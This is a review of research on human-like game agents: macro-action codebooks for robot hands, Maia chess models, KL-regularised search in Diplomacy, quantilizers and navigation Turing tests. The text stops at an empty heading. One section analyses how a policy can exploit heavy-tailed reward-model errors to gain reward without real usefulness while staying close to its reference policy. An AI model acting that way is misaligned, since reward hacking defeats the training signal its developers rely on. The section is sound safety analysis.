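RLPD's results by task show where the restriction reduced performance. The last column gives scores for the 22 training recordings, calculated by applying the scoring formula to the raw distances that Guo and colleagues list.

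| Task | Success, alone | Success, MAQ | Success, HiMAQ | DTW score, MAQ | DTW score, HiMAQ | DTW score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 96% | 93% | 96% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Hammer | 100% | 56% | 62% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Pen | 62% | 42% | 64% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Ball | 14% | 17% | 23% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

In the hammer task, episodes ended after 200 steps, less than half the time people took on average. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, MAQ's success rate rose from 56 to 72 per cent. So part of MAQ's apparent loss of skill came from moving at a human pace under a time limit too short for the average demonstrator.

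People score well below 1 by this formula. The test recordings are about a third closer to one another than to the training recordings, probably because the calculation also compares each of the three test recordings with itself, at a distance of zero. A score of 0.6 is therefore better than it looks, but several agents scored higher than people did. This can happen when an agent's movement is closer to the average than individual people's movements are. If one person holds the hand at height 1 and another at height 3, they are 2 apart, while an agent at height 2 is only 1 away from each. Because the formula uses average distance, an agent can score well by staying near the middle, even if its movement doesn't vary as people's does.

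The evidence for the second codebook is weaker than that for macro actions in general. HiMAQ improved the average DTW scores by 0.03 to 0.07, but the scores typically varied by about 0.1 between training runs. Three quarters of its gain in success with IQL came from the hammer task, where success rose from 0 to 87 per cent. With RLPD, HiMAQ needed four subactions per action to beat MAQ's success rate of 52 per cent, and its success rate with two was only 44 per cent.

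When Luqman and colleagues' RLPD agent chose directly among the 16 actions, using the same codebooks, its success rate was 51 per cent, about the same as MAQ's. Choosing through subactions raised the rate to 61 per cent. Subactions add no new movements, so the benefit may come from exploration. An agent that picks subactions at random tries an action more often when many subactions lead to it.

### What 22 evaluators can establish

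Luqman and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of clips, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which was human. If the two were indistinguishable, people would pick the agent half the time. They picked HiMAQ with RLPD in 43 per cent of trials, MAQ with RLPD in 37 per cent, RLPD without macro actions in 25 per cent and plain imitation in 24 per cent.

Each person judged 24 pairs, for a total of 528 trials. If these were divided evenly among the ten agents, each agent had about 53. The 95 per cent interval for HiMAQ's result would then be about 30 to 56 per cent, and its lead over RLPD alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to 36 points. These ranges are too narrow if some evaluators were consistently better than others at spotting agents.

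The evidence that macro actions help in general is much stronger. All six agents that used them did better than all three that used the same algorithms without them, averaging 36 per cent against 19 per cent. Guo and colleagues had found the same pattern with 19 evaluators. However, the seven agents that appeared in both studies scored within two points of their earlier results. That is surprisingly close for such small panels, so the second study may not be a fully independent confirmation.

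The trials show no clear difference between HiMAQ and MAQ, but a second test provides stronger evidence for HiMAQ. Each evaluator compared 21 pairs of clips, enough to cover every pairing among the six agents and the human recordings once. The human clips won 71 per cent of their comparisons, the three HiMAQ agents 51 to 54 per cent and the three MAQ agents 36 to 48 per cent.

These percentages come from the agents' best attempts. For each agent and task, the researchers ranked 25 attempts by a combination of success and human-likeness, and took clips only from the top five. HiMAQ with RLPD fails to deliver the ball in about three out of four attempts, so someone who watched it for longer would see many more failures. The test also mixes skill with style, because every human demonstration succeeded and evaluators recognised some agents by their failures.

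The evaluators' comments give better evidence about style. In Guo and colleagues' study, RLPD opened the door almost every time, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand. One evaluator wrote that "its wrist performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely". The MAQ agent gripped the handle and turned it. In the hammer task, RLPD drove the nail in with one violent blow, while the MAQ agent struck several times and aimed again between strikes, as evaluators expected a person to do.

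### Human pieces in an inhuman whole

A codebook limits which short movements an agent can make, but not the order in which it makes them. Recordings of people playing a shooter game would surely yield one entry for a short left turn and another for a short right turn. An agent could alternate between the two and shake the view, even though people had made both movements. At 50 actions a second and nine actions per movement, it would reverse direction more than five times a second.

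Researchers who animate simulated human bodies have met this problem. *ASE* (2022) describes a controller trained to move naturally whichever skill a second network selects, but the body still jitters if that network switches skills too often. In *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation*, Bae, Won and colleagues (2025) controlled characters with randomly chosen codebook entries and measured how far each change of posture was from the nearest change in the recordings. The average distance was 2.05 with an ordinary codebook and 0.82 when the program added each entry to a second component that changed smoothly with the body's state.

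Bae and colleagues also found that characters with an ordinary codebook could walk plausibly to a target and then move awkwardly once they arrived. The reward was already at its maximum there, so nothing discouraged the odd movements.

MAQ is probably less prone to jitter than these systems because its entries last eight or nine steps and its decoder takes the hand's current state into account. But neither MAQ paper measures smoothness at the transition from one entry to the next, and Luqman and colleagues leave a smoothness constraint to future work.

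One remedy is to add a behavioural term to the training objective. *ASE* rewards the second network for movements that a trained classifier cannot tell from recorded ones, and *Progressively Learning Heterogeneous Skills in a Unified Latent Space* (2026) penalises large changes between successive choices.

In *GPC*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the choice of codes. They train a model on more than 600 hours of recorded motion to predict which codes people's movements use in each bodily state. While a character learns a new task, it may select only codes to which the model assigns a high enough probability. If four codes had probabilities of 60, 30, 7 and 3 per cent and the cut-off were a combined 90 per cent, only the first two would be available.

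This should prevent many abrupt joins, but the prediction depends on the body's present state and not on what the character has been doing, so a character might walk to a door and back for an hour while making a likely choice at every step.

### Missing situations and the people recorded

A policy with 16 entries must always choose one of them, even in situations no demonstrator encountered. The decoder will still produce a movement, but it may not be useful or resemble anything a person would do. If the door handle jammed, for example, a person might brace the other hand against the frame or give up, but recordings of 25 successful openings contain neither response.

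Guo and colleagues tested how much the agent depends on its recordings by removing some of them. MAQ with RLPD opened the door 93 per cent of the time when trained on all the recordings, 48 per cent when trained on a random quarter of them, and 3 per cent when trained on the quarter that had earned the least reward. All of those recordings showed a person opening the door, so the agent needs more than a few successful examples. Penalising the agent for departing from a human policy, as the work on chess and Diplomacy does, would at least let it try something new when the gain is large enough.

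Adding recordings would fill some of these gaps, but the agent would still copy the quirks of the particular people recorded and the equipment they used. Luqman and colleagues note that remote operation made the demonstrations somewhat jerky. One evaluator mistook a human clip for a machine because the hand overshot the ball's target and corrected itself twice. An agent that reproduced this habit would match its recordings statistically but look less human.

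## Staying close to human decisions in chess and Diplomacy

In chess, both players see the whole board and take turns, and a person could make any move that a computer chooses, so a designer has no aiming or reflexes to limit. Engines still play in ways that people find alien, and a designer who wants a human-like opponent has to change how the program chooses its moves. The usual method is to train a policy to predict the moves in recorded human games.

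### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weaker person

Chess sites have long created opponents for ordinary players by limiting how many moves ahead a strong engine looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether such engines also play like ordinary players. They sorted games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average player is rated about 1525, into nine groups by player rating, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They then measured *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a program picks the move that the person played. They left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

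Fifteen versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each with a different search limit, matched 33 to 41 per cent of human moves. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, even the version that looked only one step ahead. The versions that looked furthest ahead predicted moves best at almost every rating, so an engine far above a weak player's level predicted that player's moves better than one close to it.

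A likely reason is that an engine with limited search misses only the distant consequences of a move. An engine that looks two moves ahead never leaves its queen where the opponent can just take it, but it will fall for any trap that takes longer to work. A weak human player sometimes leaves the queen there, but may also know a ten-move plan from a book.

Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, can also be weakened by stopping its training early. The strongest version tested matched up to 46 per cent of human moves. But one mid-strength version matched 40 per cent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it did not resemble players of any particular level. A half-trained network makes mistakes because it is still close to its random starting point, which human players do not share.

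### Maia and its successors

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of network as Leela's on human games, using 12 million games for each of the nine rating groups. They called the nine models Maia.

| Program | Players it matches best | Accuracy for those players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900s | 52.9% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100s | 26.3% |
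| Leela, strongest version | 1900s | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, one step ahead | 1900s | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 15 steps ahead | 1900s | 41.1% |

Each Maia model is most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on, and less accurate for players further away in either direction. Even so, Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so a large part of human play seems to depend little on skill. Maia also predicts blunders better than Leela does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

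Later models replaced the nine networks with one. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels in a single model, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which receives both players' ratings and the last seven positions as well as the current one. It represents a rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a player rated 1500 is 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games of 2022:

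| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia (the model closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of words, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a method that needs much less computation. It counts short sequences of moves separately for seven skill groups. Its accuracy dropped at around the 50th half-move, in the middle of the game, where positions are more varied.

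An accuracy of 57 per cent is hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. People with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, so no program can match them all. A more accurate program can also be less human-like statistically. Suppose that 60 per cent of people play A in some position and 40 per cent play B. A program that always plays A matches people's moves 60 per cent of the time, although it never plays B. One that plays A and B in the same proportions as people matches their moves only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time.

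### Searching without losing the human style

Agents trained only to imitate people have trouble matching their strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that Maia 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games. Maia predicts the most natural move without doing the calculation that strong players do.

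McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues showed that this effect depends on how the program searches. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time, favouring moves that have led to good results so far and moves that have a high probability under the human policy. A constant sets the weight of the human policy. The program mostly plays the move it calculates to be best when the constant is small, and barely departs from human habits when it is large.

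| Human policy | Accuracy without search | With search, best constant | With search, smallest constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Professional Go players | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Accuracy improved only slightly, but the programs also became much stronger. Some settings predicted human moves better than the same policy without search and won more than 90 per cent of games against it. Search improved predictions most for the strongest chess players, and the best constant was smaller for them. Both results would be expected if stronger players calculate more than weaker ones.

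These results suggest how to choose the number that sets an agent's distance from the human policy. A designer can try several values and keep the one with which the agent best predicts games the policy was not trained on.

### The piKL formula

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues wrote the trade-off into the objective itself, in a method called piKL. Let *τ*(*a*) be the probability that a person would choose action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the expected value of that action, and *π*(*a*) the probability that the agent will choose it. The agent maximises

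Σ *π*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *τ*)

where KL(*π* ‖ *τ*) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)]

The KL divergence is zero when the agent chooses exactly as people do, and grows as the agent puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. The number *λ* is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each *π*(*a*) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives *Q*(*a*) − *λ* ln[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)] = constant, and therefore

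*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

Suppose people choose A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, where A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. At *λ* = 1, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272 for B, so the agent chooses B with probability 0.272/1.172, or about 23 per cent.

| *λ* | Probability of B | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
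| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| near 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

The agent's preference for B over A depends on the difference between their values relative to *λ*. If both values were ten times larger, *λ* would have to be ten times larger to give the same behaviour, so *λ* can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the objective.

An action that people never choose has *τ* = 0, and the agent never chooses it either. If people choose an action once in 10,000 times, the agent will choose it half the time only if it is better than the alternative by *λ* × ln(9,999), or about 9.2*λ*.

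The formula also limits how far the agent can diverge from human play overall. Copying people exactly incurs no penalty, so any better policy must gain at least *λ* times its divergence in value. If the best and worst possible values differ by *D*, the divergence can be at most *D*/*λ*.

### Why self-play fails among human allies

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each player writes orders for all their units, and everyone reveals them at the same time. A unit usually cannot dislodge another without support from a third, which may belong to a different player, so players need allies. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk and can communicate only through their moves.

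An agent that learns by playing against itself can do very well in a two-player game where the players' interests are directly opposed. If it finds an equilibrium strategy in a balanced game, it will not lose on average, whatever its opponent does. That guarantee does not hold when a player needs help. Suppose two allies in Diplomacy each have a unit next to an enemy province. If one attacks and the other supports, they take it, but if both attack, they block each other. Either ally can attack as long as both expect the same thing, but programs that train together can settle on the opposite convention from the one people use.

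*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. In two-player Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87 per cent of the points over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3 per cent, one DORA scored 11 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that learned from human games. One SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent against six DORAs.

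DORA's strategy therefore works well when the other players are copies of itself. But when the researchers trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only 3 to 8 per cent when playing with six copies of the other. The two were equally well trained, so lack of skill cannot explain the low scores. They had probably learned incompatible conventions. The Overcooked agents that cooperated well only with copies of themselves had the same problem.

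### Human regularisation in Diplomacy

Players in Diplomacy move simultaneously, so the value of an order depends on what the other six players order. piKL therefore works in rounds. In each round, it draws an action for every player from that player's current policy, updates its estimate of how well each action does against the other players' actions, and recalculates all the policies with the formula. The agent plays according to its average policy over the rounds.

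Values here are shares of the game's points, from 0 to 1. With *λ* = 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With *λ* = 0.001, it predicted human orders less well than imitation did, but it scored higher and predicted them better than the same search with no penalty. A slight pull towards human play thus made the agent stronger, probably because the formula applies to every player and so helps the agent predict what the others will do.

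DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. An agent that began with networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play predicted 37.8 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that this second agent did well against six SearchBots, scoring 36 per cent of the points, so starting from human games helps an agent fit in with other players. But without a penalty for doing so, the agent drifts away from human play as it trains.

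In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the same group added the penalty to self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. When it plans, Diplodocus draws a separate *λ* for each player from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, to allow for some players who follow habit and others who calculate. Diplodocus itself plays with *λ* = 0.0001, except on the first turn, where it uses 0.01 to get more varied and human openings.

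The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. They trained Diplodocus-High with larger values of *λ*. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. BRBot had learned the best response to a policy that imitates people.

| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
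| Best-ranked person | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are about 4 percentage points for Diplodocus and BRBot, so the order at the top could be due to chance, but DORA was clearly worse than either version of Diplodocus.

Three expert players then judged the agents from anonymous records of seven games each. Two named Diplodocus-High as the most human-like, and one of them called it "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". The third named Diplodocus-Low. They disagreed widely about Diplodocus-Low's strength, which one called exceptional and another very weak. All three found DORA poor or weak. One thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness, because it repeatedly seemed to expect a neighbour not to attack.

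These judgements are surprising because the penalty hardly restricts what Diplodocus does in a game. At *λ* = 0.0001, an improvement of one thousandth of the game's points multiplies the odds of an action by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The human influence must therefore come mainly from the candidate moves Diplodocus's trained policy proposes and its predictions of the other players. An agent that expects its neighbours to behave like people has a reason to send signals they will understand and to avoid provoking them.

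*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same approach to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with different values of *λ* for players of different skill. The reference policy stays fixed throughout training, so that the agent cannot gradually move away from human conventions.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which also negotiates in English. Private conventions are an even greater danger here, because programs that invent their own language can't use it with people. Meta AI explains that Cicero uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, and piKL then looks for better actions that stay close to those predictions. Cicero's language model turns the resulting plan into messages. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average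 and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

### Quantilizers

The piKL agents use human data to play well among people. A related proposal, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called a *quantilizer*, uses such data to limit the harm from an objective that leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

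A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by how well they score on the objective. Starting with the best, it keeps actions until the probabilities that people would choose them add up to a fraction *q*, then picks among them in proportion to the probability kept for each. If people choose A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and B scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 keeps all 10 of B's percentage points and 40 of A's 90, so it chooses B 20 per cent of the time. At *q* = 0.2 it chooses B half the time, and at *q* = 0.1 it always chooses B.

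Let *ρ*(*a*) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing action *a*. Actions outside the top fraction have probability zero, and those inside have their human probability divided by *q*, so for every action

*ρ*(*a*) ≤ *τ*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that the objective ignores, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding over all actions gives

Σ *ρ*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *τ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

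The expected damage is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if a person acted. Suppose one human trade in 100,000 causes 1,000 units of damage, an average of 0.01 per trade. With *q* = 0.05, the average is at most 0.2, and it reaches that only if the harmful trade is among the top 5 per cent.

The main attraction of the method is that the designer does not need to know what the harm is. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation pushed every omitted attribute to its minimum, and the designer would have had to notice the omission to prevent this. But the guarantee is only as good as the human behaviour it is based on, and it weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 decisions separately with *q* = 0.5 could make a harmful sequence up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely than people would. Quantilizing over plans for the whole series avoids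 this multiplication, but the agent then has to compare entire plans.

A quantilizer also has to be worth its extra risk compared with plain imitation. *When to use quantilization* argues that a quantilizer is the best choice when some fairly common human actions do much better than the average human action. Otherwise, plain imitation is usually better.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty gives a similar guarantee, but only if the objective is bounded. When values lie between 0 and 1, the piKL formula cannot make any action more than e^(1/*λ*) times as likely as it is among people. That factor is 148 at *λ* = 0.2 and about 22,000 at *λ* = 0.1.

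In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what this means for language models, which developers often train on a reward learned from people's judgements, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The learned reward equals the true usefulness of an answer plus some error. They proved that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If the error is *light-tailed*, so that large values become rare very quickly, relaxing the penalty leads to arbitrarily useful policies. If it is *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

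A hypothetical case shows how the penalty can fail to prevent such a policy. Suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², so that under the reference policy it exceeds a million once in 10¹² actions. An agent follows the reference policy 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise seeks out an error that large. Its average reward rises by about 1,000 or more. Its KL divergence is roughly 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02, so even at *λ* = 100 the penalty is only 2. If the error were exponentially distributed instead, it would exceed a million with probability e^(−1,000,000). The same behaviour would then have a divergence of about 1,000, and at *λ* = 100 the penalty would far outweigh the gain.

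A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose an action with such an error at most once in 10¹⁰ times, however large the reward.

Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so the failure is more a concern for future objectives than for present ones. The games above are also fairly safe, because a win is the highest possible score. An agent that maximises a score without an upper limit is more exposed, since a bug that awards millions of points could outweigh any penalty for playing strangely.

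### Which people the reference describes

A human reference policy always describes a particular group of people. Most Lichess games involve players of intermediate skill, so a model trained on all the games equally would mostly reflect how those players play. Monroe and colleagues resampled the games so that every skill level counted equally in training, and gave the model each player's rating.

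Players differ in more than rating. Monroe and colleagues cite work that reliably identified individual players from a few of their games, which would be impossible if everyone with the same rating played alike. A policy for a whole group may therefore have a combination of habits that no single player has. If half the group likes to attack and half likes to defend, an agent that draws each move from the group's statistics may start an attack, retreat and start again. Giving the model the previous moves should help, since they show which plan is under way.

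Some researchers model individuals instead. *Matilda* (2026) uses Maia-3 to model the general population and learns how strong players and particular individuals differ from it, including players rated above 2500. It reports that an earlier system, Maia4All, could model a person from only about 20 games. A model of an individual is clearly better than a model of the average player for a sparring partner that should play like a specific upcoming opponent.

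The human reference also depends on when its games were played. Go players have learned from AlphaGo's shoulder hit, so a policy trained only on pre-2016 games would treat some modern moves as inhuman. According to *Matilda*, the Go program KataGo has a human-imitation network that accounts for both playing strength and era.

Maia's developers tested it without the moves of players who were nearly out of time, and Monroe and colleagues left such moves out of training because they are erratic. Excluding these moves makes prediction easier, but people do panic when they are short of time, and a policy trained without such moves cannot learn how they play then.

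### Whether to copy mistakes

A practice opponent should make the mistakes people make, since learning to punish them is part of the game. A tutor needs to predict a pupil's mistakes without recommending them. A teammate should expect mistakes from its partner and avoid making its own. Diplodocus similarly plans for other players with high values of *λ* while playing with a low one itself.

The more a human mistake lowers the chance of winning, the more piKL suppresses it. Suppose people make a certain blunder 30 per cent of the time, and it lowers their chance of winning by 0.5. At *λ* = 0.2, the agent makes it only about 3 per cent of the time. If an equally common but harmless habit lowers the chance by 0.02, the agent keeps it about 28 per cent of the time. This seems ideal for a strong player with a human style, but it would make the agent a poor practice opponent for beginners, who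 blunder often.

Pure imitation does not reproduce mistakes exactly either. Bakhtin and colleagues say that their imitation policy for Diplomacy blundered more than people do, so BRBot learned to exploit errors that real opponents seldom made. In chess, when the weakest Maia models mostly choose the most likely move, they seem to play better than the people they learned from. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move in a position is often sound. To build a believable opponent rated 1100, a designer would have to let it choose less popular moves as often as people do, and then check its rating in games against real players.

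## Who decides what looks human, and the Navigation Turing Test

Researchers can compare a chess program with millions of recorded human moves because the same positions recur. In most video games, two players almost never face the same situation. Designers of these games also tend to care more about whether people take the agent for a person than whether it matches recorded moves, so they ask people to judge, as the BotPrize did.

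Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, applied this approach to a single ordinary activity, running from one place to another. They also trained programs to predict the judges' verdicts, because having a panel judge every new version of an agent is slow and expensive.

### The test

The researchers used a commercial combat game with the fighting switched off. The player starts on an island, jumps across to the main map, which is about 500 by 320 metres, and runs to one of 16 possible goals. Seven people who knew the map well recorded 140 runs.

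Two agents learned the same task by reinforcement learning. They earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and lost some for falling off the map and for every step. At each step they could do nothing, move forward, or turn left or right by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. The *symbolic* agent received a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal. The *hybrid* agent also received a coarse image showing the distance to the surfaces in front of it. Devlin and colleagues expected the hybrid agent to look more human because people also navigate by sight.

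The judges were 60 employees of the researchers' organisation, in two groups of 30. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos and decided which video in each pair was more likely to show a human. Six pairs showed a human and an agent (the hybrid agent for one group and the symbolic agent for the other), and four showed the two agents. The researchers matched the goals within each pair, hid a name tag, and cut the last one to three seconds of the human videos, when the players had stood still to stop the recording.

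Judges picked out the person 84 per cent of the time against the hybrid agent and 77 per cent against the symbolic one, so the hybrid was slightly easier to tell from a human. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they chose the hybrid as the human 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 62 per cent in the second.

So the hybrid agent seems more human by one comparison and less human by the other. This may be partly because all 30 judges in each group saw the same six human-agent pairs, so one or two odd clips could shift the average. The gap between 78 and 62 per cent is harder to explain this way, because the researchers had matched the agents' videos across the groups. They suggest that what the judges had seen in other pairs affected their verdicts.

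### How well classifiers matched the judges

A *classifier* is a program that sorts examples into categories, in this case human and agent. Devlin and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on 100 human runs and 198 agent runs, labelling each run by who had actually produced it and without using the judges' verdicts. They then tested the classifiers on the videos the judges had watched, which came from other players and another saved version of the agents.

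| What the classifier received | Chose the same video as most judges, human against agent | Chose the same video as most judges, agent against agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 48% |
| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 40% |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 43% |
| Each video compressed into a single image | 72% | 48% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | 23% |
| The route drawn on a map | 58% | 53% |

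For every pair that included a person, most judges correctly identified the person, so the middle column also shows how often each classifier did. The best two classifiers were right about as often as an individual judge. On pairs of agents, however, no classifier did clearly better than chance, and one usually disagreed with the judges.

The most successful classifiers received only the character's positions, and nothing about the camera or the scenery, which the judges could see. One of them reached the judges' verdicts without even using the order of the positions. It labelled each position human or agent and then counted the labels, so it may have learned only that people and agents run through different parts of the map.

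### An agent that passed

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built a third agent for the same test. They watched the two earlier agents and noted three faults: wild camera swings and sudden turns, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They then changed the hybrid agent by adding a penalty for each fault and giving it turns of 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 and 90 degrees so that it could steer more smoothly. The penalty for each wall collision was 0.05 points, so 20 collisions cancelled the reward for reaching the goal.

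The researchers recruited judges online and showed each six pairs of videos. All three agents reached the goal in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill should not have affected the judges' verdicts.

| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct choices | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67% to 100% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83% to 100% |
| With penalties and finer turns | 92 | 50% | 50% to 50% |

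The researchers count an agent as passing if the interval includes 50 per cent, the score that guessing would produce. Only the new agent passed.

This is good evidence that simple penalties can make an agent look much more human, but it doesn't show that the agent moved exactly as people do. With six pairs, a judge's score can only change in steps of about 17 percentage points, so the median is a coarse measure. If every judge had a 57 per cent chance of being right about each pair, the median would still be 50. Judges could also score 50 per cent when the agent and the person were clearly different, if they reliably spotted the agent in three pairs and reliably mistook the person for the agent in the other three.

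The researchers changed the penalties and the available turns together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The builders of UT^2 noticed that people often bump into walls, so the penalty for collisions may even have removed a human habit.

### What the judges looked for

The judges also explained their choices. Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, studied hundreds of such assessments, concentrating on an agent that had passed. In the fuller study of 2023, two annotators sorted 395 explanations into six themes:

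- smoothness of movement, including the camera
- whether the character seemed to know where it was going
- whether it avoided collisions
- whether it responded to its surroundings, for example by staying on a path or collecting useful items
- resemblance to how the judge would play
- a feeling that the judge could not explain

The first three closely match the faults the researchers had already penalised. The researchers had found these faults by watching the agents, not by reading the judges' comments, so the comments provide some independent support for penalising them.

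Judges mentioned the same themes when they explained why one video looked human and why the other did not. Milani and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs about what AI can do affect whether a theme makes a video look human to them. Someone who thinks of programs as efficient may take a direct route as a sign of a machine, while someone who thinks of them as clumsy may take it as a sign of a person.

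The wording of a test can influence these beliefs. Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human. The later study asked which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world", and told judges to assume the human was a competent player who knew the map. A judge with these instructions has less reason to accept hesitation or a wrong turn as human. The new wording does not explain why the third agent passed, because judges who received it still identified the two older agents.

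### Judges who play and judges who watch

A spectator can focus fully on how a character moves but cannot test the character. A player can test an opponent by circling it or waiting to see whether it responds, but doing so changes the game. Even, Bosser and Buche (2021) reviewed earlier experiments in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, then tried to find a way for people to judge bots in Unreal Tournament 2004 while playing normally.

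The researchers first tried to hide the purpose of the experiment. Sixteen engineering students played against bots and one another, and after each match they answered ten questions about the music, the map, the length of the match and the opponent. Eleven still guessed that the experiment was about the bots, and five said they had changed how they played.

The researchers then ran an open contest at a French AI conference, where 60 judges each played against three bots and one person. The judges rated the people clearly more human than the bots. Among the bots, one called A Human Guy came first and AOP came third. A Human Guy mirrored its opponent, as MirrorBot had in the BotPrize.

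For the third experiment, Even, Bosser and Buche copied the forms that players of online games use to report cheats. They told participants that some players might have access to a cheating technique, though nobody did, and asked them to report anything suspicious while trying to win. Ten participants each played against A Human Guy, AOP and one person, and another seven played only against people.

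The contest winner, A Human Guy, now did worse than AOP. Participants reported it 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.7 times for AOP. With ten participants, this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.20), but the researchers plausibly suggest that a mirroring bot does well in the contest because it copies the judges' own odd behaviour, which makes them think it is judging them too. Nobody behaves that way in a normal match, so a bot built simply to play the game has the advantage.

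About 85 per cent of the reports of suspicious play in this group concerned bots. Two-thirds of the opponents were bots, so a bot received nearly three times as many reports as a person. Yet when asked in a questionnaire how many bots they had faced, these participants guessed 0.6 on average, while those who had faced none guessed 0.7. People evidently noticed something wrong with the bots but did not recognise them as bots. Perhaps they took them for cheats, since the instructions had mentioned cheating. The reports and the questionnaire therefore gave opposite impressions of the same matches.

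The length of the test also matters. While choosing bots for the contest, the researchers saw some become repetitive after three minutes, for example by running back and forth along one path. The agents in the navigation test finished in about 12 seconds. A clip of that length could be too short to expose a bot whose repetition would give it away within a single match.

### What judges know about the game

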